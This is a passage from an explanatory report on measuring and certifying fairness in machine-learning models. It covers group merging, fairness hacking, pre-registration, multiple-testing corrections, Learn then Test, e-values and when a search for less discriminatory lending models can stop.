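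The researchers then looked closely at a model with a median amount of variation, a random forest trained without race as a feature and without the two smallest racial groups. It scored 0.638 when they tested everyone and kept all nine groups separate. Its other scores were:

| People tested | Nine groups | Two smallest left out | White people against everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
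| No military service | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| US citizens | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Los Angeles | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Largest region | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| San Francisco | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Region with largest share of White people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Merging all the minorities into one group is enough to lower the score from 0.64 to 0.02. Simson and colleagues write that this model can reach a perfect 0, but the lowest value they report for it is 0.02.

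Merging minorities into one group lowers the measured gap partly because differences between them cancel out. Suppose a model correctly identifies 60% of White people who have public insurance, 66% of the 4,000 publicly insured people in one minority and 36% of the 1,000 in another. The merged group has a true positive rate of (2,640 + 360) / 5,000, which is also 60%. The measured gap is therefore zero, although the model misses nearly two-thirds of the publicly insured people in the smaller minority.

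### Tiny groups and odd test populations

Every score above 0.65 in the table comes from testing a single region or city. Few people would defend such a test for a system meant to serve everyone, though real datasets have similar limits. COMPAS, for example, covers one county in Florida. A company with an unfair model would have no reason to choose most of these tests, which make the model look worse. Without the four local tests, the scores range from 0.02 to 0.65, and this model would no longer count towards the 94.51%. That percentage is good evidence that the measure is unstable, but it overstates how far a company could lower a typical score.

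Very small groups explain much of the rest. The two groups left out in the middle column made up only 0.33% of the training data, yet removing them from the test halves the score. In Los Angeles the score is the same with or without them, perhaps because the local test data included nobody from either group. Choosing a city can therefore unintentionally exclude a group from the comparison.

Comparing more groups also raises the largest gap by chance. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.60 in every group, and the test includes 100 actual positives from each. The largest measured gap will average about 0.055 with two groups and 0.145 with nine. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves that several common summaries of disparity are too high on average for this reason. Slides in *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) add that such summaries can't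 fairly be compared across different groupings. For the variance between groups, they give a correction:

$$\text{corrected variance} = \max\left(0,\ \text{measured variance} - \text{average squared standard error}\right)$$

If the measured variance is 0.0040 and the average squared standard error is 0.0024, the corrected variance is 0.0016. The standard deviation between groups then falls from 0.063 to 0.040.

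So the score of 0.64 probably overstates this model's unfairness, while 0.02 may hide a real difference between minorities. The intermediate score of 0.33 may be unreliable too, because some of the seven remaining groups are probably also small. A team that wants to know how the model treats these groups needs more records from them, or at least needs to report how uncertain the results are.

### Merging and dropping groups is common

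Researchers often merge or drop small groups without meaning to mislead. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) reviewed 142 publications. Of the 59 that used COMPAS and gave enough detail, 38 dropped some racial groups, 20 merged them, and one kept the data as they were. In 53 of the 59, only two groups remained. Asian and Native American defendants appeared as separate groups in one paper.

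The same review examined nine papers that used a Portuguese bank's marketing records. Between them, the papers used seven combinations of dataset version, protected attribute and grouping, including three ways of dividing people into two age groups. The reviewers trained 13 models under each combination and ranked them. Rankings by F1 score had an average correlation of 0.747 between combinations, but rankings by equalized odds difference had a correlation of only 0.04.

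This is partly to be expected, because some combinations compared age groups and others compared married with unmarried people, and a model can be fair across age groups but not across marital status. But the choice of model did affect fairness, since the models' equalized odds differences spanned an average of 0.10 within each combination. Therefore, a team can't assume that the fairest model under one definition of the groups will be among the fairest under another.

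Sometimes the groups being compared are wrong. Ten of the 22 papers that used German Credit said they had extracted each borrower's sex, but Simson, Fabris and Kern point out that the dataset doesn't contain this information. The German Credit gaps between men and women in the previous section would therefore be doubtful even with a larger sample.

### Hacking within one metric

Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, distinguish hacking within one metric from hacking between metrics. In the first, someone measures the gap for many protected attributes, such as race, age and marital status, and reports only the convenient results. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and a model with no bias on any of them. Some attributes still showed large gaps by chance, and at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 would look like discrimination.

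They also trained a logistic regression on a US survey of medical spending to predict how much people use healthcare, and measured gaps for 134 attributes. The table shows their results for race before and after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of attributes. The minus signs depend only on which group comes first.

| Measure | Gap | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
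|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | −12.1% | −23.8% to −0.3% | −33.4% to 9.3% |
| Error rate | −6.4% | −10.1% to −2.7% | −13.1% to 0.4% |
| Selection rate | −8.4% | −11.8% to −5.0% | −14.6% to −2.2% |

After the correction, only the gap in selection rates is still significant. (Meding and Hagendorff say in their text that the error rate gap is, but its interval includes zero.)

They recommend such corrections as a defence against hacking, but a company that wants to pass could use them to hack. The racial gap in true positive rates was no longer significant after the correction because the researchers had also tested 133 other attributes, including whether people were widowed. A company could make an unwelcome result about race non-significant in the same way, by testing extra attributes that nobody had asked about.

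### Hacking between metrics

In the second form, someone fixes the attribute and searches for a metric that gives the desired result. Meding and Hagendorff applied 12 metrics to race in the medical data. Four indicated a bias against White people and eight a bias against Black people. For widowhood, two indicated a bias against widowed people and ten a bias against everyone else. The 12 metrics aren't 12 independent tests of whether a model is fair, because these counts include gaps too small to be significant, and one metric, the difference in base rates, compares the recorded outcomes and doesn't depend on the model.

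A stronger demonstration is their simulation of a model whose accuracy differed by 70 percentage points between two groups. Three metrics showed no significant bias, including the selection-rate gap and the average odds difference, which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates. A lending example with the same difference in accuracy shows how this can happen. Suppose half of each group would repay:

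| | Reference group | Protected group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| True positive rate | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.75 | −0.70 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The bank approves half of each group, so the selection-rate gap is zero. The average odds difference is also zero, because it averages the signed gaps in true and false positive rates, which cancel. But in the protected group, the bank mostly approves people who will default and refuses people who would repay. The equalized odds difference, which ignores the signs, is 0.70.

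Metrics can also disagree when nobody is hacking. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than White ones to have received a medium or high COMPAS score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race. Both claims can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of people with high scores and 20% of people with low scores reoffend, but half of the first group and a quarter of the second have high scores. Among those who don't reoffend, 33% of the first group and 14% of the second had high scores. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of hacking.

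### How far the comparison with p-hacking holds

Fairness hacking, like p-hacking, involves running many analyses and reporting the best one. But a p-hacker wants a significant result, while a company defending its model usually wants an insignificant one, which is easier to get because a small sample is enough. In the medical data, the corrected interval for the gap in true positive rates includes both zero and 33 percentage points, so it is not evidence that the model is fair. Meding and Hagendorff recognise that fairness hackers may want either result, but the correction they use limits only false alarms.

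The analogy is weaker still for hacking between metrics. In the lending example, the gap in selection rates really is zero and the gap in true positive rates really is 0.70, so no statistical correction can reconcile them. The evaluations by Simson and colleagues don't fit neatly into either category, because they kept the metric and the attribute fixed and still lowered a score from 0.64 to 0.02 by merging groups. A policy that names only a metric and an attribute would allow this.

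### Reporting every defensible evaluation

Simson and colleagues propose that developers report a model's scores under all the evaluations they considered. This takes little extra work because it requires no retraining. A regulator who saw the table for the random forest would notice that it scores 0.02 only when the minorities are merged. They also published an interactive version of their results, where readers can pick any model and see all its scores.

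This remedy's main weakness is that someone must decide which evaluations to include in the report. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman discuss the same problem in social science in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*. Two teams ran many analyses on the same surveys of teenagers. One concluded that any link between digital technology and well-being was small, and the other found a substantial negative link between social media and girls' well-being. In another case, a critic found that much of the variation in a large set of results came from analyses that were unjustified once the research question was clear.

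Comparing White people with everyone else shows whether minorities as a whole get different results, while comparing nine groups shows whether any group does. Scores of 0.02 on the first comparison and 0.64 on the second are answers to different questions, so putting both in one histogram would exaggerate the uncertainty about either. A report should group the scores by question and explain why each question is relevant.

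Rohrer and colleagues also warn against treating the most frequent result as the most likely one. Eight of the random forest's 28 scores are 0.02. A company could raise that share by adding more broad test populations with the minorities merged, but readers would learn almost nothing new from them. A stricter rule would require the model to pass every defensible evaluation, but the company would then have an incentive to argue that the unfavourable ones are indefensible. If the required evaluations had to include groups of three people, almost no useful model would pass.

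People affected by a system could help to draw up the list. *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability* (Simson, 2026) summarises a study in which laypeople gave input on how to build a model. Their choices generally led to fair and accurate models, and were particularly effective at preventing groups from being left out. The study was about designing models, so it is only indirect evidence that laypeople would choose good evaluations.

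The list of fairness measures can also be too narrow. In *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness*, Broden, Simson and Kern (2026) studied models that give a set of possible outcomes for each person instead of a single prediction. The method they used can guarantee that the set contains the true outcome for, say, 90% of people overall, but not for 90% of each group. The guarantee still holds if this rate, called coverage, is 92% for nine-tenths of the population and 72% for the rest. Across 900 ways of building models from German employment records, they found that choices that reduced uncertainty did not always improve coverage for each group. Testing only single predictions would not have revealed this.

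### Registering the evaluation in advance

A team can limit its freedom by registering an evaluation plan before it sees any results. Meding and Hagendorff recommend this, along with justifying the choice of metric and always reporting confidence intervals. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) proposes a two-phase version for predictive models in general. It argues that registration lets readers see which analyses the researchers planned, which they added later, and whether any planned results are missing from the final paper.

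The plan for a fairness test needs to cover the groups and the test population as well as the metric. A bank might commit to comparing approval rates for every racial group with at least 500 applicants, using all applications from the first half of the year, and to allowing a maximum gap of 0.05. It would also list the smaller groups, say how it will report on them, and fix the decision cutoff. If the bank later merged two groups, anyone could compare the result with the plan and ask why.

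A registered evaluation plan can still be a bad one. A bank could register a comparison of White applicants with everyone else, follow it exactly, and still hide a large gap for one minority. It could also try several evaluations privately and register the one that its model passes. To prevent this, an outside auditor could withhold the test data until the bank has filed its plan, and could ask for a wider set of evaluations to be published alongside the registered one. The registered evaluation would determine whether the model passes, and the others would show how much that result depends on the choice of evaluation.

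## How can a threshold be certified after many models were compared?

To certify a fairness threshold, a team must show that the chosen model's true disparity is below it, with a small, known chance of error. A low score from the search is not enough, because the lowest of many measured disparities underestimates that model's true disparity on average, an effect called the winner's curse. For this reason, Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, describe grid search and Bayesian optimisation as best-effort methods, which improve a measured score but don't bound the chance that the true value is unacceptable. A team can get such a bound by measuring the chosen model on new data or by correcting for the number of models it compared.

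### A test set used once

The simplest safeguard is a test set that the team uses only once, to measure the model it has chosen. Because the test records did not influence the choice, ordinary statistical methods apply even if the team tried thousands of configurations.

Suppose the threshold is 0.10 and the chosen model has a gap of 0.05 on the test set. The bank wants at most a 5% chance of certifying a model whose true gap is above 0.10. The measured gap must then be at least 1.645 standard errors below the threshold. If the reference group is four times as large as the protected group, and a model right at the threshold would have selection rates of 0.50 and 0.40, the number of protected people needed is

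$$n_{\text{prot}} \ge \frac{1.645^2 \times \left(0.40 \times 0.60 + \frac{0.50 \times 0.50}{4}\right)}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 330$$

With four times as many reference applicants, the test set has about 1,650 people. A bank with 10,000 applicants on file would have to keep about a sixth of them out of training and searching.

Even this is optimistic, because a model with a true gap of 0.05 will have a measured gap above 0.05, and so fail, about half the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the bank needs about 3,750 people, including about 750 in the protected group.

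The selection-rate gap doesn't depend on repayment, so the bank can measure it on recent applicants, including those it rejected, without waiting to see who defaults. The bank does need repayment outcomes to measure equalized odds.

A team whose model fails will be tempted to try the runner-up on the same test set. If five models all have true gaps exactly at the threshold, and their errors are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes a 5% test. The team could plan for this by testing up to five models at the 1% level, but each model would then need stronger evidence to pass.

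### Repeated splits and nested cross-validation

One split can be lucky, as the experiments on d-hacking showed, so researchers often repeat the split many times and average the results. This shows how much the gap depends on which records went into training. But if 100 splits of the same 1,000 people each put 20% of the records in the test set, every person appears in about 20 test sets, so the splits are not independent samples. If these 1,000 people are a lucky sample, the average is wrong too. Choosing the configuration with the lowest average is also subject to the winner's curse.

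Cross-validation splits the data into, say, five parts and uses each in turn as the test set. If a team uses the resulting scores to choose a configuration, those scores are no longer an unbiased measure of it. *Nested cross-validation* solves this with a second loop. The team sets one part aside, runs the entire search by cross-validation on the rest, and measures the winner on the part it set aside. It then repeats this for each of the other parts. With 100 configurations and five parts in each loop, this takes about 2,500 training runs, five times as many as ordinary cross-validation.

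Nested cross-validation evaluates the search procedure, not a particular model. Suppose the winners from five outer folds have gaps of 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.14, an average of 0.066. The team then reruns the search on all its data and deploys the winner, which could resemble any of the five. The team can use nested cross-validation to judge whether its search tends to produce models with gaps below 0.10, but not to certify that the deployed model's gap is below 0.10.

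### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, developed a method that can certify several configurations at once. It treats each one as a separate hypothesis:

1. Fix a list of trained configurations, then take *calibration data* that played no part in training or in drawing up the list.
2. For each configuration λ, state the null hypothesis that it is unacceptable, which here means that disparity(λ) > τ.
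3. Calculate a p-value, which measures how surprising such a low disparity would be if the null hypothesis were true.
4. Apply a correction that keeps the chance of certifying even one unacceptable configuration below a chosen level δ, such as 5%.
5. Use any configuration that passes. If none passes, certify nothing.

The guarantee covers all the certified configurations together, so the team may pick the most accurate of them using the same calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated the method on image recognition and medical spending, not on fairness between groups, but it works for any measure that has a valid p-value.

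The choice of null hypothesis determines whether a small sample makes a model harder or easier to certify. Learn then Test assumes that a model is unfair until the data show otherwise, so a team with too little data can't certify anything. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the opposite null hypothesis and certifies a model if the confidence intervals for its disparities include zero, so a small sample makes it easier to pass, as in fairness hacking. Suppose a bank measures a gap of 0.10 on 100 protected and 400 reference applicants. The 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.21, so the model would pass, although its true gap could be 0.20.

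A certificate from Learn then Test applies to the exact model that the team tested, including its random seed. Engineers often retrain a chosen configuration on all the data before deploying it, which produces a new model that the certificate doesn't cover.

Farzaneh and Simeone also describe a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected share of unacceptable configurations among those certified. It lets more configurations through, but it is a poor fit for a team that will deploy only one model. If 20 configurations pass and on average 5% of them, or one, is unacceptable, the team might choose that one because it looks the most accurate.

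### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides δ by the number of tests. With 100 configurations and a δ of 5%, a configuration needs a p-value of at most 0.0005 to be certified. The chance of wrongly certifying a given unacceptable configuration is then at most 0.05%, so the chance of wrongly certifying at least one of the 100 is at most 5%, however the errors are related.

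In the bank's example, with a measured gap of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.10, the correction has this effect:

| Configurations tested | Standard errors below the threshold | Protected people needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 330 |
| 10 | 2.58 | 800 |
| 100 | 3.29 | 1,310 |
| 1,000 | 3.89 | 1,830 |

Testing 100 configurations instead of one requires four times as much data, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 40%. A national lender may easily have enough data, but a lender with 200 protected and 800 reference applicants does not. There, a single model could pass with a measured gap of up to 3.6 percentage points, but with 100 tests, a model would pass only if the measured gap favoured the protected group by nearly three percentage points.

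Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when the models' errors are correlated. With the correlation of 0.8 from the earlier example, a correction that estimates this correlation by resampling the data would need only about 830 people in the protected group for 100 tests.

Testing 100 configurations instead of one protects a team against a poor first choice. The team could choose one configuration on the validation data and test only that one, for which 330 protected people might be enough. But if that model fails, the team has nothing to deploy and has already used its test set.

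### Testing a gap

The standard p-values in Learn then Test are for a loss that has a value between 0 and 1 for each person, such as whether the model made a mistake. The risk is the average loss over everyone. A gap is the difference between two averages, each taken over a different group. It doesn't fit this form because it has no value for a single person, and its uncertainty depends on both group sizes.

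With large groups, the team can divide the distance between the threshold and the measured gap by the standard error and use the normal distribution, as in the calculations above. For small groups, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses a Bayesian test that simulates many sets of selection rates compatible with the data.

A team that wants a guarantee for any sample size can use Hoeffding's inequality, which for a difference between two groups gives

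$$p = \exp\left(-\frac{2\,(\tau - \text{measured gap})^2}{1/n_{\text{ref}} + 1/n_{\text{prot}}}\right)$$

when the measured gap is below τ. This makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it requires more data. In the example, one test needs about 750 protected people instead of 330, and 100 Bonferroni tests need about 1,900 instead of 1,310.

An adverse impact ratio of at least 0.80 is equivalent to

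$$\text{rate}_{\text{prot}} - 0.80 \times \text{rate}_{\text{ref}} \ge 0$$

so a team can test it as a difference too.

If a model must satisfy several limits, the team calculates a p-value for each and uses the largest. An unacceptable model breaks at least one limit and passes the test of that limit with a probability of at most δ, so no further correction is needed. This method works for a limit of 0.10 on the gap in either direction, with one test for each direction, and for the equalized odds difference, which is the larger of two gaps. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) uses it to extend its guarantee beyond selection rates. Each of the two equalized odds tests uses only part of the sample. If half of the protected group would repay, a test of true positive rates needs about twice as many protected people as a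 test of selection rates.

### Testing in a fixed order

*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids dividing δ. Before looking at the calibration data, the team orders the configurations from most to least promising. It then tests each one in turn at the full 5% level and stops at the first failure. The team can certify an unacceptable configuration only if the first unacceptable one in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

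Suppose five configurations, in the order they will be tested, have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.020, 0.070 and 0.030. At the 0.05 level, fixed-sequence testing certifies the first three and stops at the fourth, so it never tests the fifth, even though 0.030 is below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction for five tests requires a p-value of at most 0.01, so it certifies only the first two.

The result of fixed-sequence testing depends on the order, because if the first configuration fails, the team certifies nothing, even if the other 99 are excellent. Sometimes there is a natural order. For linear models, a team could start with the strongest penalty on the weights, which usually gives a small gap, and work towards weaker ones. When the best starting point is uncertain, Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several places and dividing δ among them. With 20 starting points, each test uses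 a level of 0.25%, five times the Bonferroni level for 100 configurations. In their experiments, fixed-sequence testing certified considerably more than Bonferroni did.

They also describe a more flexible version in which every configuration starts with its own share of δ. When a configuration passes, its share goes to its neighbours, such as models with slightly different settings. This suits searches where acceptable configurations tend to lie close together.

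### Pareto testing

Most fairness searches vary many settings at once, so the configurations have no natural order in which to test them. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, split the calibration data in two. They use the first part to find the Pareto front and rank the configurations on it by how likely they are to meet the limits. They then test these configurations in that order on the second part, stopping at the first failure. Among those that pass, they choose the one that does best on a measure that has no limit, such as accuracy.

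Splitting the data can let a bank certify larger measured gaps, even though it leaves fewer people for testing. With 1,310 protected people, a bank that tests 100 configurations with Bonferroni can certify measured gaps of up to 0.05. If it uses half of these people to choose the order of testing and half to test at the full 5% level, it can certify gaps of up to about 0.065, provided that no earlier configuration in the sequence fails. A bad order reduces the number of configurations that pass but does not invalidate the guarantee.

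Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues mention differences between groups of users as a reason to want such limits, but their experiments are about reducing the computation language models need. They tried 6,480 ways of removing parts of a text classifier on five tasks, with a limit on the loss of accuracy and a 10% allowed chance of exceeding it. Pareto testing found models that needed less computation than those found by the other certified methods. When they instead chose the model that needed the least computation among those whose measured loss was within the limit, the true loss exceeded the limit in more than 10% of runs.

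One of their techniques is useful for certifying a fairness limit for a single group. Suppose a bank wants to refuse at most 25% of creditworthy protected applicants. It scores each of these applicants 1 if refused and 0 if approved, and gives everyone else a score of 0.25. The average score over all applicants is then at most 0.25 exactly when the bank meets its limit. This turns a limit for one group into a limit on an overall average, which the standard p-values can handle. The technique can't certify a limit on the gap between two groups' refusal rates, because the limit for one group would then depend on the other group's unknown rate.

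*Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) improved the search by focusing it on the small part of the Pareto front that is relevant to the final test. If the limit on error is 5% and there are 5,000 calibration cases, a model needs a measured error of about 3.5% or less to pass at the 10% level. Models with a much higher error will fail, and models with a much lower one have probably given up more fairness than necessary, so the search concentrates on configurations with an error close to 3.5%.

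In this paper's fairness experiment, the researchers trained neural networks on the Adult data to predict income, varying the weight of a penalty on the selection-rate gap between men and women. They used 3,618 people to guide the search, 4,522 to certify models and 4,523 to measure the result, and trained only ten configurations. The initial configurations ranged from 15.4% error with a gap of 0.145 to 22.5% error with a gap of 0.01. Across 50 random splits on this and three other tasks, guided search nearly always did better than the alternatives on the measure without a limit.

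However, the method certified only the error in this experiment. The gap had no limit, and the method chose the certified model with the smallest gap, so the winner's curse still affects that model's measured gap. To certify fairness, a team would have to set the limit on the gap and minimise the error instead. The method allows this, but the gap would need a suitable p-value, and the experiment gives no evidence of how many models would pass.

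### Testing as data arrive

An ordinary p-value is valid only if the team fixed the sample size in advance. If a bank recalculates it every week as new applications come in, and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, its chance of certifying an unacceptable model is well above 5%. *E-values*, which allow this kind of repeated checking, are never negative and average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The chance of an e-value reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so a value of 20 is enough to certify the model at the 5% level.

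One can think of an e-value as the winnings of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the gap is at least 0.10. The bank takes one applicant from each group at a time and sets d to 1 if the model approves only the reference applicant, −1 if it approves only the protected applicant, and 0 if it treats both the same. It then multiplies its money by

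$$1 + 0.1 \times (0.10 - d)$$

which is 0.91, 1.11 or 1.01. If the true gap is 0.10 or more, the average multiplier is at most 1, so the bank can't expect to make money. If the gap is smaller, the money tends to grow. The bank may check after every pair and certify the model the first time it has 20 dollars. With 100 configurations and a Bonferroni correction, each would need to reach 2,000 dollars.

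If the true selection rates are 0.50 and 0.45, the e-value takes about 1,200 pairs on average to reach 20. A test with a fixed sample size would have a 50% chance of certifying the model with about 530. If both rates are 0.50, the e-value needs only about 400 pairs. E-values therefore require more data than a fixed-size test in borderline cases, but they let the bank stop early when a model is clearly fair and continue when the evidence is inconclusive.

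Farzaneh and Simeone use e-values to extend Learn then Test, so that a team can decide as it goes which configurations should get more labelled data. They also combine e-values with automatic labels, which they correct using a smaller number of human labels. They apply these methods to image classification, wireless networks and prompts for language models, so it is unclear how well the methods would work in a fairness search. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) applies the betting approach to group fairness, for auditors who want to monitor a system continually instead of fixing the size of the audit in advance.

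### Correcting the winner's score

*Inference on winners* proposes a way to correct the score of a model chosen for having the smallest gap when a team has no fresh data and must reuse the data used to select it. The safest correction is to widen the confidence interval enough to cover all the candidates at once. With 100 models, a 95% interval then extends about 3.5 standard errors in each direction instead of two. For the bank with 200 protected applicants, the interval extends 0.135 in each direction.

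This is excessive when there was little real competition. Chance probably didn't decide the winner if one model's measured gap is 0.02 and all the others are above 0.20, but it probably did if 50 models are between 0.02 and 0.03. In *Inference on Winners* (2024), Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed estimates and intervals that account for how far ahead the winner was. A purely conditional interval, calculated from how the data would look given that this model won, can become extremely wide when the race is close, so they also propose a hybrid that limits its width. Zrnic and Fithian's correction in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) also adapts to how strong the competition was. It works however the candidates' errors are related, which matters when all the models share a validation set.

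These methods save data but can't always replace a fresh test, because they require a description of which candidates the team compared and how it chose among them. A team that discarded models along the way, or used its judgement to weigh accuracy against fairness, may not be able to describe its selection precisely enough.

### Can an existing algorithm be made fairer?

A certificate that a gap is below 0.10 doesn't say whether a fairer model was available. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, test that question directly. Their null hypothesis is that no permitted algorithm is both fairer than the current one and more accurate for each of two groups. The test works as follows:

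1. Split the data at random and use one part to find a promising alternative by any method.
2. On the other part, calculate three p-values, for higher accuracy in each group and for a smaller gap. Resampling the data (the bootstrap) gives these p-values without a separate formula for every measure.
3. Keep the largest of the three, since the alternative must be better in all three respects.
4. Repeat with new random splits and take the median p-value.
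5. Conclude that the algorithm can be improved if the median is below half the chosen level, or 0.025 for a 5% test.

The repeated splits protect against manipulation. An analyst who wants to show that a company's algorithm can be improved could try many single splits in private and report the one with the lowest p-value. A low median is much harder to get by luck, because half of the splits must give low p-values. Auerbach and colleagues prove that enough repeated splits are safer than one. For a 5% test, seven are enough if the p-values are independent, although p-values from splits of the same data are not. A dishonest company could manipulate Learn then Test in the same way, by trying several divisions of its data until it finds one that lets it certify its model.

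They applied the test to an algorithm that a hospital used to choose patients for a care programme, enrolling the 3% with the highest risk scores. The data covered 43,202 White and 5,582 Black patients. They measured accuracy by how many active chronic illnesses the enrolled patients had in the following year, and unfairness by how much that number differed between the groups. Under the hospital's algorithm, enrolled Black patients were sicker than enrolled White patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be enrolled. The table shows averages over seven splits, with a random forest as the alternative.

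| | Hospital's algorithm | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic illnesses, enrolled Black patients | 6.54 | 7.60 |
| Chronic illnesses, enrolled White patients | 5.13 | 7.35 |
| Difference between groups | 1.41 | 0.25 |

The median p-value was 0.0001, which is strong evidence that the algorithm could be improved. The measured difference fell by 82%, but the largest reduction the test could support without a loss of accuracy was 64%. A careful report would give the 64% figure. The conclusion also depends on how accuracy is defined. When the researchers required the programme to select patients with higher healthcare costs instead, the test could not establish an improvement.

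A test can fail because no better algorithm exists, because the sample is too small, or because the method of finding alternatives is too weak, so a company can't use a failed test as proof that its model is the fairest available. A successful test shows that the search method can find improvements, but it doesn't certify a particular replacement. Auerbach and colleagues recommend running the method on all the data to get a single algorithm, which is itself untested.

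### What no certificate covers

All these methods assume that the people in the calibration data come from the same population as the people who will face the model's decisions. MAPIE's *Risk Control*, a guide to software that implements Learn then Test, lists this among the method's assumptions. The bank in the earlier example, which moves from a city to a rural area, therefore has to test its model again on applicants there.

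Wrong labels can also hide a gap. Suppose 500 protected applicants are creditworthy, but billing errors cause the records to show 100 of them as defaulters. A model trained on such records refuses those 100 and approves 300 of the other 400. Its measured true positive rate is 300 out of 400, or 75%, which may equal the reference group's, but its real rate is 300 out of 500, or 60%. More data with the same errors would make the bank more confident that the gap is zero. Certificates for selection rates avoid this problem because they don't use labels, but the model may still have learned from wrong labels.

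Imputed group membership causes a different error. A lender that doesn't record race may estimate it from surnames and addresses. Suppose the true approval rates are 50% for reference applicants and 35% for protected applicants, a gap of 0.15. Suppose also that 90% of the people labelled as reference and 70% of those labelled as protected really belong to those groups, and that labelling mistakes are unrelated to the lending decisions. The measured rates are then 48.5% and 39.5%, a gap of 0.09, and with enough data the lender could wrongly certify that the true gap is below 0.10.

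If mistakes in identifying applicants' groups are related to the lending decisions, the measured gap can be larger than the true gap. For example, protected applicants who live in wealthier, mostly White areas may be more likely both to get loans and to be mistaken for reference applicants. Unless the lender knows the group membership of some applicants, it can't tell how large the error is or whether it makes the gap look larger or smaller.

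## When has a search gone far enough?

A bank that certifies its model's gap is below 0.10 can still be asked whether another week of training would have found a fairer model. The answer could always be yes, because the next configuration might beat all the earlier ones. Critics of a duty to search have raised this objection. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2022 blog post by Pace, who complained that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed" and that nobody knew how much time and money lenders were expected to spend.

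Black and colleagues answer part of the objection by pointing out that it usually isn't hard to find a model less discriminatory than the current one, even though finding the least discriminatory model is. They ask lenders only for a reasonable search. Laufer and colleagues also argue that a less discriminatory algorithm can't be defined by numbers alone and that the definition needs a standard of reasonableness. But lenders still need to know how much searching is reasonable. For linear models, the solver that Gillis and colleagues built can end the search by proving that no fairer alternative exists. Neural networks and large forests have too many possible versions for such a proof.

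Some companies set their own limits. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people about fair lending work. One described a firm that spends a fixed sum on training alternatives and treats the result as evidence that it could not have done better. Another firm limits how often its developers can run an automatic bias check, because someone who tried 150 versions could indirectly work out demographic information. Neither limit depends on what the search has found. With a budget of 100 models, a firm could train the last 90 without any improvement, or stop while new models are still regularly beating the best one.

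### Weighing one more model against its cost

Hays and colleagues treat the search as a stopping problem. After each model, the firm compares the cost of training another with the value of the improvement it can expect. If c is the cost of one more model and b is the value of reducing the gap by one unit, the firm should stop when

$$\text{expected reduction in the gap from one more model} \le \frac{c}{b}$$

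Suppose the bank pays $100 to train and check each model and values each percentage point off the gap at $1,000. A gap of 1 is 100 percentage points, so b is $100,000, and the bank should stop when the expected reduction from one more model is 0.001 (a tenth of a percentage point) or less. If one more model isn't worth training, a larger batch isn't either, because each extra model costs the same and adds no more expected improvement than the one before.

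This would be simple if the bank knew how the gaps of its possible models were distributed. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 0.20, the bank could calculate that training another model is no longer worth $100 once its fairest model has a gap of 0.02 or less. One model in ten would be that fair, so the search would take ten models on average. But the bank knows only the models it has trained, and it might have been unlucky with them. It therefore needs an upper bound on the expected reduction that holds with high probability.

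### A bound in two parts

The expected reduction is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average size of the improvement if it does. Hays and colleagues bound each part separately.

The size is the easier part. If the best gap so far is u, no model can improve on it by more than u, because a gap can't fall below zero. For the chance, they prove that after t models it is at most

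$$\bar p_t = 1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

for t of at least 2, where δ is the allowed probability that the bound ever fails. With t = 101 and δ = 0.05, the expression in brackets is 2,001, and the chance is at most about 0.073. If the best gap is 0.05, the expected reduction from model 102 is at most 0.05 × 0.073, or about 0.0037.

The next table compares this bound with two simpler figures. One is the average chance that a new model sets a record, which is 1/(t + 1) because each of the t + 1 models is equally likely to be the fairest. The other is a 95% bound for a bank that looks only once, after a number of models it fixed in advance.

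| Models trained | Average chance | Bound for one planned look | Bound for any number of looks | Largest expected reduction if the best gap is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.083 | 0.238 | 0.412 | 0.0206 |
| 101 | 0.010 | 0.029 | 0.073 | 0.0037 |
| 1,001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.0005 |

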